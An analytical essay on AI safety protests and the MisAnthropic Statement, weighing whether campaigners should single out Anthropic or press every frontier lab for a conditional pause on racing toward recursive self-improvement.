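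Protesters can more simply write down in advance what they expect. During the 2025 strikes, a sceptic asked Trazzi for predictions they could check at the end of the year. Trazzi said he was confident the strike would prove to have done good, and some months later he offered a 22-minute documentary about it as his answer. An organiser's film will naturally feature the employees who approved. Trazzi would have been more convincing if he had predicted a number, for instance that 50 Google DeepMind staff would publicly back a conditional pause by December, and then counted them.

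## Whether it is fair or wise to single out the more careful company

When Trazzi argued for a hunger strike at Anthropic in 2025, he accepted that it was the more safety-conscious company. Some critics agree but object that a careful company can do damage that a careless one can't, or that being more careful than OpenAI is too low a standard for a company that thinks AI could kill everyone. Other people with the same fears think the focus on Anthropic is unfair, or that it will backfire. These are separate complaints, because a campaign can be unfair and still work.

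### One respected company as a shield for the rest

Elmore calls Anthropic "the most insidious AI company". She thinks it does the same harm as its rivals by trying to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), and does further harm by presenting itself as the company that can build it safely. She argues that this has spread the idea that somebody can, though nobody has shown it. She writes that many people feel unable to oppose the AI industry unless all of it is bad, so one respected company makes it harder to regulate any of them.

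Elmore gives no evidence of how many people think this way, and a careful company can also have the opposite effect. After Anthropic endorsed safety bills in California and Illinois, its rivals would have found it harder to tell legislators that no AI developer could accept such rules. So Anthropic may make the public less hostile to the industry while making modest laws easier to pass. On balance, that is bad for Elmore, who wants a pause, but perhaps good for someone who mainly wants independent audits.

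She also blames Anthropic for how it recruits. In her account, Amodei persuaded idealistic young people that they could only do safety research by building advanced AI, and many of them ended up making the models more powerful. *A mistake too critical of Anthropic specifically*, by the blogger awestover, gives nearly the opposite advice. awestover argues that people who can't be talked out of making AI more capable should do it at Anthropic, because it has a better safety culture and has made sacrifices to show that it cares.

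Both could be right, about different people. Suppose Anthropic hires 100 engineers, of whom 60 would otherwise have joined a rival and 40 would have stayed out of frontier AI. It has then moved 60 people to a more careful employer and brought 40 into frontier AI. These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have asked recruits what they would have done instead. Awestover's advice is for people choosing an employer, so it doesn't follow that protesters should stay away from Anthropic's building.

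Whether protests would leave Anthropic as the last company standing, as Elmore fears, depends on what campaigners object to. If they object to chatbots that behave badly or a chief executive who lies, Anthropic can do better than its rivals on both and keep building superintelligence. Only an objection to building it at all applies equally to every company. So despite her essay's title, Elmore is arguing more against exempting Anthropic than for singling it out, and a campaigner could agree with her and still hold the next protest at xAI.

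### The MisAnthropic Statement

*The MisAnthropic Statement*, a three-sentence statement published on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, singles out the company. It accuses Anthropic of racing to be the first to build AI that improves itself, after the company warned that such AI could slip out of people's control and put too much power in a few hands. It also accuses Anthropic of using its safety branding to win people over while weakening its pledges and lobbying for "self-serving regulation". It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and calls on readers to reject the company's "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good".

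The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) gives a different version of the statement, in which the signatories want to "curb Anthropic's political influence" and reject its "reckless bid for technological dominance". Neither phrase is on the statement's own site. The difference affects what the signatories can be said to have agreed to, because curbing a company's political influence is a fairly definite aim and the published text contains nothing as definite.

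According to Constantin's *‘Not a safe AI company’* (2026), the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, organised the statement. The Center describes its role more modestly in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), saying it has "joined a rare coalition", but the contact addresses on the statement's site are the Center's.

Many of the signatories are people one would expect, including Elmore, Joep Meindertsma, who founded PauseAI, and Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project. Nobel laureates and Fields medallists also signed, as did Rutger Bregman, who had promoted the boycott of ChatGPT earlier in the year.

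Other names are more surprising. Guillaume Verdon founded the "effective accelerationism" movement, whose members want AI built as fast as possible. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, which has the worst safety grade of the main American developers, and now runs River AI. Dan Hendrycks, the executive director of the Center for AI Safety, told reporters that "people in this coalition disagree on almost everything". He said they were united by the danger of a company that convinces itself its dominance is for the greater good.

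Such a broad list makes it harder for Anthropic to dismiss the criticism as the work of one faction, but the breadth depends partly on vague wording. The Center for AI Safety accuses Anthropic of lobbying to weaken safety bills. According to 404 Media, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, made almost the reverse complaint, blaming Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" and accusing it of using fear to get rules that suited it. People with either complaint can sign a sentence about "self-serving regulation", even though a much stricter law backed by Anthropic would please some of them and confirm the suspicions of others.

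The coalition therefore agrees in its judgment of Anthropic but makes no common demand of the company. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, was more specific in the institute's own release. He wants Anthropic to stop pursuing RSI immediately and to push for a law that makes its competitors stop too.

Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, called Anthropic "the most guilty of all the AI companies" on RSI. The institute's evidence includes a leaked 2023 investor presentation, in which Anthropic promised an algorithm for "AI self-teaching", and the disclosure in Anthropic's listing paperwork that Claude writes more than 90% of its own code. This is good evidence that Anthropic is pursuing RSI and has been interested in it for years. It can't show that Anthropic is guiltier than its rivals, because outsiders know much less about what they are doing.

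### Whether Anthropic acts on its beliefs

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also signed the statement. He complains that Anthropic does not act on its stated beliefs, which is roughly the complaint in the opening sentence.

People at Anthropic hold alarming beliefs about the technology they are building. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, wrote in September 2026 that recursive self-improvement could outrun people's ability to control it and should be pursued "very carefully, if at all". Evan Hubinger, the senior safety researcher who puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, said he believes Anthropic "is trying its best", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). But he added that it has no plan yet for making superintelligence behave as intended and is not clearly on track to have one.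 Most people would expect a company that thought this about its product to stop making it. When AI company staff and leaders asked Washington that summer for help in slowing down, the former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky replied, "They could just stop", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

Anthropic argues that stopping alone would leave it behind its rivals and do little to reduce the overall risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69*. A *New York Times* essay by Jasmine Sun, which Tadepalli quotes, reports that some Anthropic employees asked whether the company should stop training better models now, even without a guarantee that OpenAI would do the same. Amodei rejected the idea and told them the company could pace itself without harming itself. Sun summarises the strategy as a belief that Anthropic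 has to keep winning to keep the world safe.

The case for being at the frontier is that a company there can try out safety methods on the most powerful models and has some standing when governments and rivals discuss rules. Raemon, who went to protest at Anthropic, describes the strategy similarly and thinks it could have been worthwhile. Anthropic also defends its conduct. After Jacob Coxon's resignation in September, a spokesperson claimed "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and pointed to its tests for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

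If Anthropic is right about the effect of its presence, it can consistently believe the danger is enormous and stay in the race. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% if Anthropic leaves and 18% if it stays. An executive who is terrified of catastrophe should then stay. Critics can dispute those figures, as Raemon does, who suspects that Anthropic's enthusiasm for recursive self-improvement (RSI) makes OpenAI keener on it too. Whether Anthropic's presence lowers the risk is a question of fact, but nobody can rerun the past few years without Anthropic to settle it.

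Elmore has a better reply. She accuses Amodei of "selective counterfactuals", meaning that he compares a world where Anthropic builds AI with one where somebody worse does, and leaves out what Anthropic could do to stop anyone from building superintelligence. Suppose Anthropic stayed in business but put its money and influence into campaigning for a ban that covered everybody. It would lose some of its lead, so the risk would be 18.5% if the campaign failed, but 2% if it succeeded. Campaigning would then be less risky than quietly staying in the race as long as the chance of success was above about 3%. These numbers are invented, like the others, but a company with Anthropic's money and access to politicians would not need to be very optimistic to think a campaign worth trying.

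The complaint that Anthropic doesn't act on its beliefs largely concerns what it asks governments for. Raemon thinks its leaders have steered towards "milquetoast regulations" that come nowhere near making the world safe. In October 2026 the press obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been sharing with congressional offices. The Future of Life Institute says experts overwhelmingly criticised the draft for weakening state efforts and protecting too little against catastrophe. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, replied that the draft put the company's published proposals into legal language and did not include everything the company wanted. He said Anthropic was still working out whether Amodei's ideas about pacing the frontier could become policy, because they were so new.

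Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, argued that when a company circulates a bill, people take it as what the company is asking for, so opening with a compromise is a bad sign. This seems fair, since Congress will probably weaken whatever it receives, and a company that fears human extinction could at least have started with a stronger version. The criticism also seems more useful than a general charge of hypocrisy, because Anthropic could respond by publishing a tougher bill.

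A gap between belief and behaviour is common and may not be a sign of insincerity. Pho found one in the AI safety movement, whose members talk about the end of the world but are often reluctant to take drastic measures. Many of them presumably have jobs and families and aren't sure that drastic measures would work. Anthropic's staff could give similar reasons, but unlike a protester who does too little, they are building the thing they are afraid of.

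How much that difference matters is a question of values. Elmore thinks it is wrong for anyone to try to build superintelligence without a scientific consensus that it is safe and without the public's consent. On that view, it doesn't matter if Anthropic's presence lowers the risk from 20% to 18%, because the company has no right to impose either risk. Someone who judges actions only by their consequences would care about little besides that reduction. A safety index can't resolve this disagreement. Elmore's view doesn't determine which company to protest, though, because every frontier company equally lacks the public's consent.

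### What a campaign teaches the other companies

Before the campaign against Cognition began, Johnston worried in *Being mindful of the incentives created by pressure campaigns* about a tactic that many of Anthropic's critics now use. Another group was running advertisements that quoted AI executives on how badly AI could turn out. Johnston saw the appeal, since most of the public would be astonished to learn what these executives believed. But Johnston thought it was good for executives to speak openly about extinction, because legislators and the public then take the risk more seriously. If campaigners use these remarks against executives, the executives may stop making them. Companies may also hesitate to publish an imperfect safety policy if it brings them more criticism than having none.

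Animal welfare groups use praise to reward companies that are ahead of their competitors. When the restaurant chain Popeyes committed to better treatment of the chickens it buys, the group Mercy for Animals publicly commended it. Johnston doubted that the writer of the press release thought Popeyes had ended animal abuse. The praise signaled to Popeyes and its competitors that the group would reward companies ahead of the others and put pressure on those behind. Johnston admitted that immediately demanding more might feel appropriate, but doing so would have taught companies that they get punished even when they make progress.

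The risk of penalizing the more careful company is greatest when campaigners judge each company against its own statements. Suppose one company rates the danger of its technology at 8 out of 10 and takes precautions adequate for a danger of 5, while a rival rates its own at 2 and takes precautions adequate for 2. By this standard the first company is worse, because its precautions fall 3 points short of its rating while the rival's match its rating. But if the danger is really 8 for both, the rival is worse, because its precautions fall short by 6 points and the first company's by 3. The first company could also meet the standard without making anyone safer, by lowering its rating to 5.

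Anthropic's critics can fairly respond to the comparison with Popeyes by pointing out that Popeyes had just made a commitment, while Anthropic had just dropped one. Campaigners can reward companies for improving and punish them for backsliding without discouraging caution. By that standard, Anthropic deserved criticism for changing its pause commitment in February 2026. It also deserved credit for endorsing the state bills, but the MisAnthropic Statement gives it none.

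Johnston's argument can support the critics in another way. Campaigns often lead companies "to look better, rather than doing more to be better", and Johnston compares this to specification gaming, in which an AI system satisfies the letter of its instructions but defeats their purpose. Protesters who spare a company because of its reputation for caution are rewarding it for looking better. Praise should go to particular actions that outsiders can check.

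Johnston later signed the MisAnthropic Statement, which opens by using Anthropic's own warning against it. Johnston may not have had a change of mind, since Anthropic had weakened its promises in the meantime. But the Future of Life Institute's release is harder to reconcile with the earlier advice. It ends a list of Anthropic's failings with Hubinger's estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone. Hubinger had volunteered that figure in September, after a colleague resigned, and about ten weeks later campaigners were using it against his employer. That gives other researchers, and the company's communications department, a reason to keep such estimates private.

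There is little sign so far that executives at Anthropic have learned from protests to keep quiet. Amodei published his warning about RSI a year after Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside his office. The effect on other companies would be harder to see, because an executive who watched what happened to Anthropic and decided to say nothing would leave no evidence.

### Helping rivals and losing allies

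Defenders of Anthropic also worry that investors or customers who turn away from it may go to a company with weaker safeguards, which is the problem of substitution again. This worry applies directly to the MisAnthropic Statement, which was partly a message to investors, although its practical effect was probably small because the share offering still broke records. Several signatories also run technology companies. That doesn't make their criticism wrong, but Anthropic could use it to dismiss them.

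Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, had defended Anthropic in the earlier row with Sacks, calling it "one of the good guys". He contrasted it with other laboratories that clearly disregarded safety, in an apparent reference to xAI. This comparison answers somebody who claims that Anthropic is the worst company, but not Elmore, who objects to what all the companies do.

Fortune (2026) reported Coxon's view that OpenAI and Anthropic were both more focused on beating each other and their global competitors than on safety. If he is right, a campaigner who criticises only Anthropic for racing is treating similar conduct differently. That might still be sensible, for example because Anthropic's staff are more likely to listen, but then the campaigner should give that reason and not imply that Anthropic races harder.

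Some people who take the danger seriously have decided they can do more from inside an AI company. Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, to help Anthropic design Claude's character. A campaign that treats everyone at the company as an enemy could lose such people as allies. Raemon, although a critic, describes how the criticism probably feels to them. They know how hard they work on safety and how much they and the company have given up for it, and then they hear activists say that people at Anthropic think the problem is easy.

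Tadepalli thinks this fear makes protesters too timid. He helped organise the 2022 strike by graduate students at the University of California, where most of the students he talked to liked their own supervisors and worried about damaging the relationship. The organisers explained that the strike was about the university, not any one professor, and did not soften their message. The professors he spoke to understood. He argues that people at Anthropic who agree that RSI is dangerous will understand too, however forcefully anyone protests against the company.

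The comparison is encouraging but not very close. The students wanted better treatment from an institution that would carry on as before, and their supervisors had little to lose if they won. Protesters at Anthropic want its researchers to stop an important part of their work, and many of those researchers own shares in the company. The researchers also don't depend on the protesters, whereas professors have good reason to maintain a working relationship with students who go on strike.

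Sun reports in her essay that Amodei urged employees to stop listening to outside activists, so some of them probably were listening. But he may have persuaded them to stop, and a louder protest would make it easier for him to describe the protesters as hostile. Protesters could ask the employees they already know whether harsh criticism drives staff away.

### Naming every company

Campaigners can avoid much of this argument by making the same demand of every company. Stop the AI Race has tried this in its marches through San Francisco. Its demand has changed, as the notices Trazzi posted before three of the marches show.

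| March in 2026 | Companies on the route | Who was to act | Demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 March | Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI | Chief executives | Say whether they would stop developing new frontier models if every other major laboratory credibly did the same |
| 11 July | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | Chief executives | Promise to stop building more powerful models on condition that the other big AI companies, and China, stop too |
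| 17 September | OpenAI, Anthropic | San Francisco's mayor and Board of Supervisors | Declare an "AI Emergency" and enforce a pause in the city |

A conditional pause answers the charge of unfairness because no company has to give up its position while the others advance. Anthropic's main argument is that its competitors would carry on without it. If that is the only reason it is racing, it should be willing to promise to stop when they do. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by carrying on whatever the others do, even though all of them would be better off if everybody stopped. That excuses a company for not stopping alone, but not for refusing to say that it would stop with the others.

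Employees may find such a march easier to join. *You Should Come to The AI Protest*, a post written before the July march, was addressed partly to people who work at the companies. It argues that they would not be opposing their employers, because the companies had already hinted at support for a pause in principle without committing to one. It also suggests that nervous employees make a conditional pledge to come only if enough of their colleagues do. If only one person from a company came, the story might be about that person, but with ten it would be about employees in general.

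The companies have come close to agreeing. *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (Sloan, 2026) quotes a statement from the Anthropic Institute, part of the company, which expects that Anthropic would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier did so in a way everyone could verify. Sloan thought the spirit of the marchers' demand "shines clearly through". But the statement also requires verification systems that don't exist yet, and Trazzi has complained that an executive who "expects" to do something hasn't committed to it. Elmore writes that she was told Anthropic could not agree to a conditional pause because it would be "anti-competitive". This objection has some merit because competition law can forbid rivals from agreeing to hold back a product, but it is also a reason to ask the government for permission.

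The promise also has a logical gap. Suppose every chief executive promised to pause if all the others paused. None has paused yet, so nobody's condition would be met, and all of them could carry on without breaking their word. The promises would help maintain a pause once it began, but they wouldn't start one.

A commenter on the July post preferred a version in which each company would commit to stop developing more powerful AI once every major company had made the same commitment. The first companies to sign would give up nothing at the time, and the last signature would start the pause for everyone. Campaigners could then fairly concentrate on whichever company had not signed. Because the companies would foresee this, some might refuse to sign early or argue about which Chinese developers count as "major". Somebody would also still have to check that they had all stopped.

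### What the joint marches give up

A campaign against every AI company can be easy for each one to ignore. A crowd marching past three offices needs a message that fits all of them, and an executive can respond with general sympathy, as several have, and wait for the other companies to act first. Protesters who target one company can ask more specific questions. At Anthropic in November, they could ask about the evidence the company had redacted from METR's report, or about its statement to investors.

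The marches haven't really covered all the companies either. In March, Stop the AI Race skipped Google DeepMind because of Hassabis's remark at Davos. "Demis has taken the first step," the organisers wrote on the event page. This was the kind of reward for moving first that Johnston recommends. Four months later the marchers went to Google DeepMind but not to xAI, whose promise they would need just as much. The page for the second march still credits Hassabis with his remark, but lists him among the executives who have to make a public statement.

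The organisers could reasonably say that being open to a pause is not the same as committing to one. Still, Hassabis gained little by being open to it, and the company with the lowest safety grade of the four faced no march that summer. The same page quotes Amodei at Davos saying he would "figure something out" if he and Hassabis were the only ones in the race. If that is what he thinks, the quickest way to get a promise from Anthropic may be to spend more time on the companies he doesn't trust.

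A shared demand attracts more kinds of people, which has advantages and drawbacks. In *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history*, one of the March speakers recalled that most of the crowd thought AI was quite likely to kill everyone. Virtually all of them had come because they knew somebody else who was going. By July the coalition had 13 groups, and Trazzi passed on the writer Scott Alexander's estimate that about half the participants would come from groups such as those opposing data centres. Hunter counted hundreds of marchers. The larger coalition could agree on stopping the race, but people who object to a data centre's water use might be satisfied if the company built it somewhere else.

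Trazzi's aim for the marches seems to have shifted from persuading executives to persuading governments. In March he wanted the chief executives to answer a question. By September, Amodei and Sam Altman had both called for government intervention in the pace of development, and he complained that the US government had not answered them. The marchers therefore went on to City Hall and invited company employees to join them in petitioning the city. The shift was only partial, since the March speaker had already wanted executives to announce that they would stop if governments could solve the coordination problem.

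When protesters target a government, it matters less which company is the most hypocritical, since a law would apply to all of them. San Francisco's government was close to the offices but a poor target, because a pause enforced only within the city would restrict Anthropic and OpenAI while leaving Google DeepMind's researchers in London free to continue. A conditional pause avoids this uneven outcome.
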